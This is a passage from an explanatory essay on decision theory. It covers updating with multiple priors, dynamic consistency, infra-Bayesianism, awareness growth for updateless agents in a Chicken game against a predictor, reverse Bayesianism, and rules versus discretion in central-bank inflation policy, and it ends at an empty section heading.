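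In *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007), Hanany and Klibanoff present a version of this urn as two pairs of choices that differ only in the prize in the branch where you have nothing to decide. If yellow pays nothing in our urn, the plan to choose red is worth $30 and the plan to choose black may be worth nothing, so you plan to choose red and later do so. A maxmin agent's best plan for a ball that isn't yellow therefore depends on the prize for yellow. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, that your preference between two options should not depend on what they pay in cases where they pay the same.

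### Two ways to update a set

The standard rule for updating a set of priors, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, is to condition every prior on what you have observed and drop only those that gave the observation a probability of zero. The main alternative, *maximum likelihood* updating, keeps only the priors that gave the observation the highest probability and conditions those.

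"Not yellow" is most probable if all sixty unknown balls in the urn are black. An agent that updates by maximum likelihood therefore becomes sure that they are, and gives black a probability of 2/3. It then chooses black whether yellow pays $90 or nothing. It had planned to choose black when yellow pays $90 but red when yellow pays nothing, so the rule moves the reversal from the first pair of choices to the second.

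*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2015) compares the two rules with the example of Kate, who is saving for retirement and has consulted three experts. She then learns that unemployment has risen, which rules out growth.

| Expert | Growth | No change | Shrinkage | Probability given to "no growth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7/12 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| Second | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
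| Third | 1/12 | 1/3 | 7/12 | 11/12 |

If Kate conditions every prior, she gives the first expert as much standing as before, even though he did much worse than the others. If she uses maximum likelihood, she listens only to the third and ignores the second, who did nearly as well. Kovach proposes a compromise in which Kate keeps a prior if the probability it gave the observation is at least some fraction of the highest that any prior gave. The first expert scores 5/11 of the maximum and the second 10/11, so with a threshold of one half she drops only the first. A disadvantage is that the order of the news can matter, since an expert whom Kate drops early cannot recover. Conditioning every prior is the only version of the rule that is sure to avoid this.

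Both extremes do worse when the agent starts out knowing nothing. In *Updating confidence in beliefs*, Hill (2022) imagines an investor who has no idea how often a new drug works, so her set contains every prior over its cure rate. The drug then cures 75 of the first 100 patients. If she conditions every prior, the probability that it cures the next patient can still be anything from 0 to 100%, because for any cure rate, her set includes priors so concentrated near it that the data hardly change them. If she uses maximum likelihood, she concludes that the probability is exactly 75%, as she would have after three cures in four patients.

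### Hill's confidence levels

Hill's solution is to rank beliefs by how confident the agent is in them. The agent has several sets of priors, one inside another. The larger the set, the vaguer the beliefs it represents and the more confidently the agent holds them. Each level of confidence has a threshold, and the agent drops any prior that gave the observation a probability below it. Higher levels have lower thresholds, so the agent draws only cautious conclusions there. After 75 cures in 100, for example, it can be highly confident that the cure rate is at least 25%, but only moderately confident that it is at least 60%. It then uses larger sets for decisions with higher stakes.

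This also lets an agent react to a surprise. Suppose a researcher assumes that a drug has the same chance of working in every trial, independently of the others, and considers cure rates of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on equally likely. She then sees 10,000 trials in which success and failure strictly alternate, ending with a failure. If she conditionalizes, she gives the next trial a 50% chance of success, because the order of the results doesn't matter under her prior. Most people would expect a success. In Hill's model, her most precise beliefs contain only her original prior, but a larger set also contains processes in which each result depends on the last. She drops the original prior because it gave the alternating sequence such a low probability. The processes that almost always alternate remain, so she expects a success.

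The thresholds have to depend on the observation, because her original prior gives an extremely low probability to every particular sequence of 10,000 results that contains both successes and failures. With a fixed threshold of 5%, for example, she would drop that prior unless all the trials came out the same way. Hill allows the thresholds to vary and suggests that it may be more reasonable to compare priors by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the observation, as Kovach does.

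Hill's researcher departs from her plan. Before the trials, she would have accepted an even bet on either result of the next trial if the first 10,000 alternated between success and failure. After seeing them alternate, she strictly prefers to bet on success. A Bayesian could reach the same conclusion by giving alternating processes a small prior probability. Hill objects that this complicates the calculations and changes how she would bet before the trials, when she was content to treat them as independent. He thinks the case for dynamic consistency is strongest when an agent knows fully and correctly what it might learn, and that surprises often give the agent reason to doubt that it had this knowledge.

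### Responses to the reversal

The urn example involves no surprise in Hill's sense, since you knew all along that you might hear "not yellow". Economists have responded to the reversal in several ways.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003) rule out reversals by requiring the set of priors to be *rectangular*. A set is rectangular if it contains every prior formed by combining the probabilities that one member gives to the observations with the beliefs that other members would lead to after each observation. Someone who conditions every prior in such a set carries out a best plan, and Kovach points out that maximum likelihood gives the same result.

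The set for the urn isn't rectangular. One prior in it makes yellow impossible, because all sixty unknown balls are black. Another makes red certain once the agent hears "not yellow", because all sixty are yellow. Combining the first prior's probability of hearing "not yellow" with the second's probability of red after hearing it gives a prior in which red is certain from the start. If you add all such combinations, the agent plans to choose red, but it also values the bet on black-or-yellow at $0, though it knows that 60 of the 90 balls would win. You could remove priors instead. But every prior has to give red a probability of exactly 1/3, and a rectangular set can do that only if it contains a single prior. In this problem, Epstein and Schneider's agent must either ignore what it knows about the urn or stop being uncertain about the odds. Rectangularity also depends on what the agent expects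 to learn, so a set that is rectangular for the question "Is it yellow?" may not be for the question "Is it black?"

Other rules for deciding under unknown odds face restrictions too. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) showed that, under a standard assumption, an agent that values a plan by working backward from its later stages must have *constant absolute* ambiguity aversion. This means that the agent's dislike of unknown odds doesn't change if every outcome improves by the same amount of utility.

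Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set of priors and let the update depend on the plan. In the urn, you could keep only the priors under which your plan is still best. If you planned to choose black, you keep those with at least 30 black balls. Black is then worth at least $45 and red at least $30, so you choose black. If yellow had paid nothing and you had planned to choose red, you would keep a different set. Your later preferences therefore depend on the prize for yellow, which you can no longer win, so they aren't consequentialist in the economists' sense.

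It would be odd if your opinion about the balls in an urn depended on the prize for yellow. Hill's survey contains a possible defense of this dependence. If two maxmin agents have the same utilities, a standard result is that one is more averse to uncertainty than the other exactly when its set of priors includes the other's. So the set reflects the agent's caution as well as its opinions, and it is less strange for caution to depend on what is at stake in other branches.

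An agent can also update every prior, foresee the reversal and plan around it. The economist Marciano Siniscalchi developed this approach, which applies sophisticated choice to unknown odds. You know that you will choose red after "not yellow", so you don't count choosing black as an available plan. You would pay up to $30 to bind yourself to black before the draw, or to place your bet without hearing from the assistant. Good's theorem therefore fails here too, although the information is free and nobody reacts to your having it. *Non-Bayesian Updating* (Epstein, Noor and Sandroni, 2008) models a related agent over an unlimited number of periods, which knows that it won't update by Bayes' rule and plans accordingly.

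Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2009) conclude that maxmin and similar rules are at fault. Hill places them among the critics who use problems with decisions over time as a reason to reject every departure from Bayesian decision theory. If they are right, you should settle on one prior for the urn, and you will never face the reversal. Hill mentions the reply that these problems have to be weighed against a strength of the rules, that they let the quality of the evidence affect the decision. A Bayesian who thinks black and red equally likely is indifferent between betting on black and betting on red, even though he has counted the red balls and knows almost nothing about the black ones.

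Some critics would give up a different part of maxmin and adopt the *unanimity* rule, under which you prefer one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every prior. In the urn example, neither red nor black is better under every prior, before or after the news, so your preference can't reverse, but you also have no basis for choosing between them. Hill (2020) defends departures from expected utility by arguing that economists have formalized dynamic consistency wrongly, and that the conflict disappears once they state it properly.

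### When the adversary chooses

In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2011) explain the reversal by treating the decision as a game. A bookie who wants you to lose picks one distribution from your set, and your best choice depends on when he picks it.

Suppose he has to fill the urn before the draw. He can make black less likely only by replacing black balls with yellow ones, and you also win on yellow, so the plan to choose black is worth $60 whatever he does. Black is still the right choice after you hear "not yellow", because he can no longer change the urn.

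Now suppose he can choose the contents after both of you learn that the ball isn't yellow. He can leave out the black balls without giving you any chance to win on yellow, so black may be worth nothing. Red is worth at least $30, but tossing a fair coin to choose between red and black is better, because it is worth $45 whatever the contents. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the best plan is an equilibrium strategy in the first game, and that the best choice after updating every prior is an equilibrium strategy in the second. They conclude that the two answers are consistent because they belong to different games. As with Omega and the demonstration flips, what you should do depends on whether the other party takes the observation into account when choosing.

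They also show how an observation can make a maxmin agent worse off. You have to predict whether Y is 0 or 1, and you know that it is 1 with probability 2/3. You will first see another number, X, but you don't know how X and Y are related. The best plan is to ignore X and predict 1, which is wrong a third of the time. After you see X and update every prior, the probability that Y is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the value of X. Statisticians call this spreading *dilation*. Your best option is now to toss a coin and be wrong half the time. Tossing a coin makes sense in the second game, because the bookie has also seen X and may make better use of it than you can.

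Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that most decisions don't involve a bookie. An agent may use maxmin because it knows nothing beyond its set of priors and wants to prepare for the worst. But the two games still help such an agent see what it is preparing for. Nobody changes the contents of Ellsberg's urn after the draw, so an agent that worries only about how the urn was filled has a reason to keep to the plan and choose black.

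### Carrying value forward from other branches

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, found a way for a maxmin agent to update step by step and still carry out its plan. Their theory, infra-Bayesianism, modifies Bayesian decision theory to handle two situations, according to an interview with Kosoy on the podcast AXRP (2021). In one, the true environment is outside anything the agent can consider. In the other, the environment simulates the agent and treats it based on what it would do later.

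An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions. It might give exact odds for every second digit in a sequence and leave the other digits open. The agent judges a policy by its worst case within each hypothesis, then averages over the hypotheses using an ordinary prior. The agent therefore assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open.

When the agent makes an observation, it does two things to each distribution in a hypothesis. It removes the outcomes that the observation rules out, without scaling the remaining probabilities back up to 1. It also records a number, the expected utility that its policy would have earned in the branches it has just removed. From then on, it judges an act by the remaining probabilities plus this number, and takes the minimum over the set. (A final step rescales everything in the hypothesis together, which doesn't change how the acts compare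 within it.)

In the urn, with k black balls and $90 for yellow, the number is 60 − k. After "not yellow", the agent compares these values:

| Black balls | Carried forward from yellow | Choose red | Choose black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 | $90 | $60 |
| 30 | $30 | $60 | $60 |
| 60 | $0 | $30 | $60 |
| Worst case | | $30 | $60 |

The agent chooses black, as it planned. If yellow pays nothing, the number is zero for every urn and the worst cases are $30 for red and $0 for black, so the agent chooses red, again as planned. Like Hanany and Klibanoff's agent, it needs to know what it would have received in the other branch, but it doesn't have to discard any priors. With a single distribution and a fixed payoff in the other branch, the number adds the same amount to every act, so an ordinary Bayesian can do without it.

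In the counterfactual mugging, the payoff in the other branch depends on what Omega predicts. Kosoy and Appel handle this by including one environment for each possible prediction and treating any mistake by the predictor as infinitely good for the agent, so a maxmin agent never counts on a mistake. Suppose the coin has landed tails. If Omega predicted payment, the agent carries forward 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 from heads, and if Omega predicted refusal, it carries forward nothing. Paying is worth $5,000 − $50 = $4,950 in the first environment and infinitely much in the second, so its worst case is $4,950. The worst case for refusing is $0. The agent therefore pays, even though it has updated on the coin landing tails.

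This device works only if the agent has some chance of showing that a wrong prediction was wrong. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver who never makes a mistake leaves the hitchhiker in the desert if he expects him to refuse to pay, so the hitchhiker can't show that he would have paid. The worst case is then death under either policy, and the agent is indifferent between paying and refusing. Kosoy and Appel can represent the problem correctly by listing the results of each policy directly, but practical learning algorithms are harder to design for problems in that form.

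Kosoy defends the worst-case rule with a long-run guarantee. If the agent's hypotheses are learnable and the true environment fits one of them, the agent will eventually do at least as well as that hypothesis implies. A reader asked why an agent should listen to its earlier self, who cared about a branch that did not happen. Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, and that such guarantees measure how well an algorithm does from the standpoint of its prior, so it makes sense for the algorithm to stay consistent with that standpoint. She also allowed that an earlier self may sometimes have reason to trust its later self's reasoning more than its own.

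The guarantee doesn't settle how to respond to Lizard World, where lizards reward agents for refusing to pay Omega on Earth. Suppose Earth and Lizard World are separate hypotheses, and the agent uses the device with one environment for each prediction. In Lizard World the agent never reaches Earth, so it can't prove the lizards wrong, and in the worst case they give it nothing, whatever its policy. Lizard World then doesn't affect its choice, so it pays Omega. But if the two worlds are part of a single hypothesis, in which a coin toss decides which one the agent is in, the agent has a chance of reaching Earth and proving the lizards wrong. The lizards' reward L then affects its choice, and it refuses Omega if L is more than $4,950, as it would under classic UDT. An infra-Bayesian agent's response to the lizards can therefore depend on how its designers divide the same possibilities into hypotheses.

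## Possibilities nobody had thought of

Whether an agent uses one prior or several, it can assign probabilities only to possibilities it has thought of, and it may have missed something important. *Awareness growth* is thinking of a possibility that the prior did not include. It differs from doubt about P1 and P2, because the AI in that example had both priors in mind from the start.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count you as aware of a possibility if you could take it into account in your present decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. So you can be unaware of a possibility because nobody has the concept yet, or because it has slipped your mind. When Iceland got its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who chose it over imported coal had no idea that burning coal would change the climate.

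Awareness can grow in two ways. Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* illustrates both with your friend Jan, who you think must be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. In a *refinement*, you divide a possibility you already had, for example by realizing that there are two kinds of liberal. In an *expansion*, you add a new possibility, for example that Jan is a leftist.

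Conditionalization covers neither case. It requires a value for P(h and o), and your prior contains none if you had never thought of h. Expansion also conflicts with your earlier certainty that Jan was a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. Conditionalizing never lowers a probability of one, so you would have to give "leftist" a probability of zero whatever you learned about her.

Being unaware of an event is different from giving it a probability of zero. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that someone who gives an event zero probability is certain it won't happen and would bet everything she owns against it. Someone who is unaware of the event has no opinion about whether it will happen.

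An updateful agent needs a new rule for its beliefs in these cases, but once it has one, it can act on its beliefs as usual. An updateless agent also has to decide whether a possibility it has just thought of should affect a policy it is already following.

### Chicken with a predictor

Macé and colleagues study this problem with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (drive straight) or swerve. Alice plays against a predictor who foresees her whole policy and chooses his best response to it. She sees his move before she makes hers. If both dare, they crash and Alice loses 10 units. If he dares and she swerves, she loses 1. If he swerves and she dares, she loses nothing.

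If Alice updates on the predictor's move, she swerves when he dares, since losing 1 is better than losing 10. He foresees this and dares. If instead her policy is to dare whatever he does, he foresees that too and swerves, so she loses nothing.

Suppose there is also a "crazy" type of predictor, who dares regardless of Alice's policy. He might be rational but have unusual preferences or, in a more realistic bargaining problem, have committed himself to a principle of fairness that Alice has never considered. Let p be Alice's prior probability that she faces the crazy type.

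| Policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if he dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is the better policy if p is more than 1/10. Below that, an updateless Alice always dares, for the same kind of reason that she would pay Omega. Always daring leaves her 9 units worse off against the crazy predictor and 1 unit better off against the normal one, so it is better on average if p is 5%. But a normal predictor never dares against this policy, so if Alice sees the other driver dare, she knows that he is crazy and that they will crash if she dares too, and she still dares.

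### Keeping or revising the commitment

Now suppose that the crazy type has never occurred to Alice. She is certain that the predictor is normal, so always daring has an expected value of zero, and she commits herself to it. Then the predictor dares. Her prior had ruled this out, and Macé and colleagues assume that the possibility of a crazy predictor now occurs to her. (She might also wonder whether her eyes had deceived her, but they leave this aside.)

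A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores awareness growth and keeps to its current plan, so a closed-minded Alice dares. This is dynamically consistent, but Macé and colleagues think it clearly undesirable if the prior left out something important. The plan can also give no guidance. If Alice discovered a rule that made the planned act impossible, she would need another way to choose, such as finding the closest policy she could still follow.

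An *open-minded* updateless agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities. The new prior is the one it now thinks it should have started with if it had been aware of all these possibilities from the outset. In the simpler of two versions, the agent then considers only the policies that fit what it has already done, and follows the one that was best at the outset according to the revised prior.

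Suppose Alice decides she should have given the two types of predictor equal probability. Always daring would then have been worth −5 and swerving when dared −1, so she swerves. Macé and colleagues offer equal probabilities only as an unrealistic illustration. They suggest Alice might do better to think about how evolution or similar processes shape the people she could meet. If this led her to a prior of 5%, always daring would be worth −0.5, and she would dare.

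Alice's revised prior is still a prior, so she doesn't conditionalize it on the fact that the predictor dared. An updateful Alice would swerve whether her revised prior was 5% or 50%, but an open-minded Alice swerves only if it is above 10%.

This is close to Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which prescribes whatever the agent would have committed itself to doing at the start. In the comments under their essay, Macé and colleagues suggest combining the two by treating the ur-prior as the prior the agent would or should have had with greater awareness. The ur-prior then changes each time the agent's awareness grows, and often the best policy does too.

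### Exploitation through awareness

Suppose Alice's revised prior would be 50%. A normal predictor foresees what she will do in every situation, including those she hasn't thought of. He knows that if he dares, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he dares. Alice loses 1 unit to a predictor who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

Macé and colleagues call an agent *exploitable* if it can meet an adversary that does best by making the agent aware of something, after which the policy that looks best to the agent does worse against that adversary than its old policy would have. They define a second version of open-mindedness that avoids this. In this version, the agent revises its policy as before unless that would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to a policy that was acceptable before its awareness grew.

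| Alice's method | After the dare | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Value if the revised prior is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | Dares | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Open-minded, best by the revised prior | Swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Open-minded, unexploitable | Dares | 0 | −10 | −5 |

The unexploitable version gives the same result as the closed-minded one here, but not in every case. If it occurred to Alice that there might be ice on the road, and no adversary stood to gain from her thinking of it, the unexploitable version would allow her to change her plan.

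In the game of Chicken, no policy can be both unexploitable and best by a revised prior above 10%. Alice has to dare to avoid exploitation, but swerve to do what was best at the outset. Macé and colleagues prefer the version that swerves, because they think the other gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. If Alice endorses her revised prior, she believes that always daring was a bad gamble from the beginning. She would also have lost the same unit if she had known about crazy predictors all along, because with the same prior she would have planned to swerve, and a normal predictor would have exploited that.

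This is a good reply as long as Alice's revised prior is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that an open-minded agent would want to remain open-minded. Macé and colleagues think that an agent that follows their preferred version would want to become closed-minded only if open-mindedness takes more computation, might lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or makes others respond differently. For example, other agents might find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

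### Whether this differs from updating

Daniel Kokotajlo has written about commitment races, in which each party gains by committing before it learns or thinks about what the other will do. In the comments, he asks what anyone gains by separating awareness growth from updating. If Alice gives in once she has thought of crazy predictors, an adversary can threaten her and wait for her awareness to grow, and she will give in without having updated on anything. Kokotajlo compares this to ordinary exploitation, in which someone discovers that you give in to threats and so threatens you.

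Macé and colleagues reply that open-mindedness lets an agent do what it would have wanted to do if it had been fully aware from the start. An agent that commits early will often have a poor prior and may be afraid to improve it by thinking further. If the right standard is the prior it would have with full awareness, the agent can keep thinking. They add that open-mindedness gives others a reason to make the agent aware only of things it would have wanted to know about from the start.

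The distinction matters most when the agent has already thought of the possibility. If Alice has considered crazy predictors and given them 5%, she learns of no new possibility from another dare. Her prior stays at 5% and she dares, so a normal predictor can't gain by daring. If she were updateful, he could gain by daring every time. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a revised prior would be harder for others to influence than beliefs that respond to all the evidence, but he wants to know how much of the problem this solves. He also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate what an agent has observed from what it has worked out by reasoning.

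An adversary might also choose which possibilities to mention. Suppose Alice has thought only of normal and crazy predictors, and gives the crazy type a probability of 12%. Always daring is then worth −1.2, so she plans to swerve when dared. If she also thought of bluffers, who dare at first but turn away if she drives on, she might lower the probability of the crazy type to 8%. Since she loses nothing by daring against a bluffer, always daring would then be worth −0.8, and she would dare. A normal predictor therefore wants her to think of crazy predictors but not of bluffers. Macé and colleagues' reply works for an agent that becomes fully aware, but Alice is only partly aware when she hasn't thought of bluffers, and she doesn't know what she is missing.

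Another commenter objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in Chicken, and that Alice should use her best probabilities when she commits. Those probabilities can reflect any suspicion that she has missed something. Macé and colleagues agree that she should include a *catch-all*, a hypothesis that everything specific she has thought of is wrong, and that this might prevent some bad commitments. But a catch-all doesn't determine what Alice should do once she has thought of crazy predictors in particular. She can still judge her commitment either as her less aware self would have or by the prior she should have had.

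### Keeping the old ratios

An open-minded agent needs some way to work out which prior it should have had. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called *reverse Bayesianism* in 2013. If A and B are possibilities that exclude each other, and you gave both some probability before your awareness grew, the ratio between them should stay the same:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

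P is your old set of probabilities and P⁺ is your new one. The rule extends a feature of conditionalization, which also preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining possibilities.

Schipper illustrates the rule with an urn that holds balls of unknown colors. You think the next ball has a 1/2 chance of being red, 1/4 of being blue and 1/4 of being some new color. You then draw a green ball. Under reverse Bayesianism, you must still think red is twice as probable as blue, but you may give green any probability below 1.

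This is a serious gap for Alice, since her choice depends on the probability of the new possibility. In the original game she had thought of only one type of predictor, so she has no ratio to preserve. Suppose instead that she had thought of normal predictors, with probability 3/4, and timid ones who always swerve, with probability 1/4. When she thinks of the crazy type, reverse Bayesianism requires her to keep the ratio of normal to timid at three to one.

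| Probability she gives the crazy type | Normal | Timid | Value of always daring | Value of swerving if he dares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71.25% | 23.75% | −0.50 | −0.76 |
| 40% | 45% | 15% | −4.00 | −0.85 |

Both rows satisfy the rule, but Alice dares in the first and swerves in the second.

Reverse Bayesianism can also be too strict. Steele and Stefánsson quote an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed, and you think every such coin has a lion on its tails side. You therefore give 50% each to heads, to tails and to the lion landing face up. Then it occurs to you that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead. If heads stays as probable as both tails and the lion, Stonehenge gets 0%. It seems more reasonable to give Stonehenge 5%, say, and lower the lion to 45%, which changes the ratio between heads and the lion.

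You might try keeping the old probabilities only on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. Steele and Stefánsson call this rule *Awareness Rigidity* and think defenders of reverse Bayesianism rely on it. The coin is a counterexample to it as well. Assuming the coin doesn't show Stonehenge, the probability of heads is now 50/95, or about 53%, up from 50%.

In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests something you hadn't thought of, that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair now seems less likely relative to ordinary friendship. Steele and Stefánsson hold that the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities can reasonably change whenever the new possibility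 is relevant to comparing them.

The surprise party is weaker evidence against using reverse Bayesianism to set an *updateless* agent's prior. Suppose that before that evening you thought friendship was nine times as probable as an affair. If the sighting had a 10% chance given an affair and a 0.1% chance given friendship, an affair is about 11 times as probable after it. Thinking of surprise parties might raise the 0.1% to 2%, which makes friendship 1.8 times as probable as an affair. Your current beliefs have changed greatly, but your prior can still be nine to one. The coin is a harder case because you haven't observed anything, so the ratio that changes is in the prior itself.

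### Repairs to the rule

In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) argues that no plausible restriction on reverse Bayesianism gives the right results. She thinks a better account must consider people's attitudes towards propositions they are unaware of. Roussos (2024) responds to her cases in *Awareness revision and belief extension* by dividing awareness growth into two stages. You first revise your picture of what is possible, then extend your beliefs to it. He argues that a rule such as reverse Bayesianism can apply to the second stage only once we have an account of the first.

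Steele and Stefánsson reject a different two-stage defense, in which you first become aware of the surprise party and keep your old ratios, and then learn something that changes them. They object that the learning in the second stage would be odd, spontaneous and unexplained. If they are wrong, an open-minded updateless agent has a further problem, because it is supposed to revise its prior when its awareness grows but not when it learns something. It would have to take account of the first stage and ignore the second.

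Schipper shows that a little doubt about one's prior can make an agent appear to violate reverse Bayesianism. His agent acts only on the prior it trusts most. Suppose it is 90% confident in a prior on which A and B are equally probable, and 10% confident in one on which A is twice as probable as B. It then becomes aware of a new event. The first prior can be extended to include this event in ten ways, each of which gets 9% of the agent's confidence. The second can be extended in only one way, which keeps the full 10%, so the agent now acts on the second prior. To an observer, it has doubled the ratio of A's probability to B's for no reason, even though it revised its confidence in the priors by reverse Bayesianism. Schipper still expects reverse Bayesianism to be very useful in economics.

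### What the arguments for updating imply

Pettigrew takes six arguments for conditionalization, a rule for updating on new evidence, and asks what each would require when awareness grows to include new possibilities. In that case, the six arguments support three different rules.

Two of the arguments compare plans for updating by their expected value. You list what you might learn, and for each plan you work out how well the resulting beliefs would serve you. But Alice can't include crazy predictors in the list without becoming aware of them. Her prior also gives her no way to work out how likely she is to think of something new, so she can't calculate the expected value of a plan for updating when she does. These arguments therefore leave her free to adopt any new probabilities.

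Two more arguments require your present probabilities to be a weighted average of those you might come to have. This requirement rules out very little. Suppose you think Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. You plan to raise the probability of the right to 7/12 if you come to divide the left into socialists and communists, and to raise the probability of the left to 7/12 if you come to divide the right in a similar way. The plan looks arbitrary, but it meets the requirement because the two changes average out. In general, you can respond to one growth in awareness as strangely as you like and still meet the requirement, if you would have responded strangely enough in the opposite direction to another.

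The remaining two select the new beliefs that are best according to your old ones. In a refinement, your old beliefs come out best by this test, so you must keep all your old probabilities. Pettigrew thinks this is too strict. If you gave 1/3 each to Jan being liberal, centrist and conservative because you knew nothing about Jan, and you then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, you could reasonably give each of the four views 1/4. In an expansion, your old beliefs don't cover all the possibilities, so they can't be used to rank new beliefs, and again anything is allowed.

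These last arguments also work only if your old beliefs still have authority over you. Pettigrew thinks they often lose it after awareness growth, because you realize that you would have started with different probabilities if you had known about the new possibility. Usually only beliefs related to the new possibility are affected. When you realize that Jan might be a leftist, you reconsider your beliefs about her politics but not your estimate of how many white rhinos are left in the wild. New evidence can have the same effect, but less often, because you have usually considered in advance that you might receive it.

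On Pettigrew's account, closed-mindedness is hard to defend once an agent has lost confidence in its old prior, because that prior is its only reason to keep to the plan. But he also holds that no rule of rationality determines when a prior loses its authority. So by his standards, Alice could think of crazy predictors and still rely on her old beliefs without making a mistake.

A betting argument does give her a reason to make p greater than zero. While she was sure that the predictor was normal, she would have paid $1 for a ticket worth $1 if he was normal and nothing otherwise. Once she has thought of the crazy type, she can see that the ticket might lose her a dollar and can't gain her anything. But in Chicken she needs to know whether p is greater than 10%. One person in her position could set p at 5% and another at 50%, and Pettigrew's arguments would not show that either was irrational.

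As Pettigrew notes, philosophers who think that a body of evidence justifies exactly one set of probabilities don't need a special rule for awareness growth, because the evidence alone determines the new probabilities. An open-minded agent that accepted this view could work out the prior it should have had, if it knew the correct method.

Macé and colleagues favor principles for assigning priors that would let the agent set a new prior whenever its awareness grew, though they expect such methods to require too much computation in many cases. The agent could also change its policy if it discovered a better principle. Suppose Alice reached 50% by treating the two types of driver equally, and later decided that she should have considered how such drivers come to exist. She could then move to 5% and go back to daring in future games, without having thought of any new type of driver.

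Macé and colleagues are particularly interested in this extension for artificial agents that might commit themselves early, but they say it isn't clear that better principles exist. One commenter thought researchers should work on this problem first because so much else depends on it. The same commenter doubted that there is an ideal prior. Without one, there could be no definite answer to whether an open-minded Alice should swerve.

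## When others respond to what you will do

The problem stipulates that Omega knows your policy, but people in ordinary life have to guess it. Savers guess how much inflation a central bank will allow, and builders guess whether a government will protect houses from floods. When people act on these guesses, your policy affects you through their actions. Choosing the best act each time can then leave you worse off, even if nobody can predict you perfectly.

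### Rules against discretion

Economists call choosing the best act in each situation *discretion*, and they contrast it with following a rule. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that discretion can do worse than a rule, because a government's results depend on what people expect it to do, and people who know that it has discretion expect it to use that discretion. Until then, Stanley Fischer wrote in 1988, discretion had seemed at least as good as any rule, because a government could always adopt a policy it found desirable.

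One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. But once houses are there, the government's best option is to pay for dams and levees. Builders know this, so they build, and the government pays. If builders knew the government had a policy of never protecting such houses, they would not build there, and the policy would cost nothing. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public is best off if everyone can copy it, but if the government allowed this every time, there would soon be few new inventions.

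Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if each decision is the best one given the past, and given that the government will make its later decisions in the same way. A sophisticated chooser follows such a policy, but it is usually worse than the best plan the government could have made at the start. They argue that this is because people have already formed their expectations when the government decides, so the government has no reason to consider how its way of deciding affected them. This can happen even if the government correctly judges all the future effects of its decisions.

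The standard model is about inflation. In the version that Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, describe, a central bank chooses the inflation rate π after people have formed an expectation πᵉ of it. Output y, measured from its normal level, is higher when inflation exceeds what people expected:

y = π − πᵉ + ε

Here ε is an economic shock with mean zero and variance s². The bank sees the shock before it acts, but the public doesn't. The bank wants no inflation, and it wants output to be k units above normal because distortions such as unemployment insurance keep normal output too low. If it cares equally about both aims, its loss is (y − k)² + π².

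Suppose the bank follows a fixed rule of zero inflation. People expect zero, output equals ε, and the expected loss is k² + s².

A bank with discretion takes πᵉ as given and minimizes (π − πᵉ + ε − k)² + π², so it chooses

π = (πᵉ + k − ε)/2

The public can work this out too. Since the shock averages zero, people expect πᵉ = (πᵉ + k)/2, so πᵉ = k. The bank then sets π = k − ε/2. Output is ε/2, and the expected loss is 2k² + s²/2.

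Now suppose the bank can commit to a policy that depends on the shock. Average inflation raises expectations by the same amount and adds nothing to output, so the best policy has average inflation of zero. If the bank sets π = −cε, its expected loss is k² + [(1 − c)² + c²]s². This is lowest when c = 1/2, so the best policy is π = −ε/2, with an expected loss of k² + s²/2.

| | Inflation | Expected loss | k = 1, s² = 1 | k = 1, s² = 4 |
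|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0 | k² + s² | 2 | 5 |
| Discretion | k − ε/2 | 2k² + s²/2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Committed policy | −ε/2 | k² + s²/2 | 1.5 | 3 |

The committed bank responds to the shock exactly as much as the bank with discretion does. The only difference is that it leaves out the constant k, which comes from trying to raise output above normal after people have formed their expectations. The bank should respond to the shock, but not to the fact that people's expectations are now fixed.

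This is cross-branch dependence without a predictor like Omega. Let k be 1, and suppose the shock is equally likely to be +1 or −1. After a shock of −1, the committed policy sets inflation at ½, for a loss of 2.5. If people expect zero inflation, the bank could reduce this loss to 2 by setting inflation at 1. But if people foresee that it will do so, they expect inflation of ¼ on average. The bank then does worse after both shocks, with a loss of 2.56 instead of 2.5 after −1, and 0.81 instead of 0.5 after +1.

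### When the public can't check the shock

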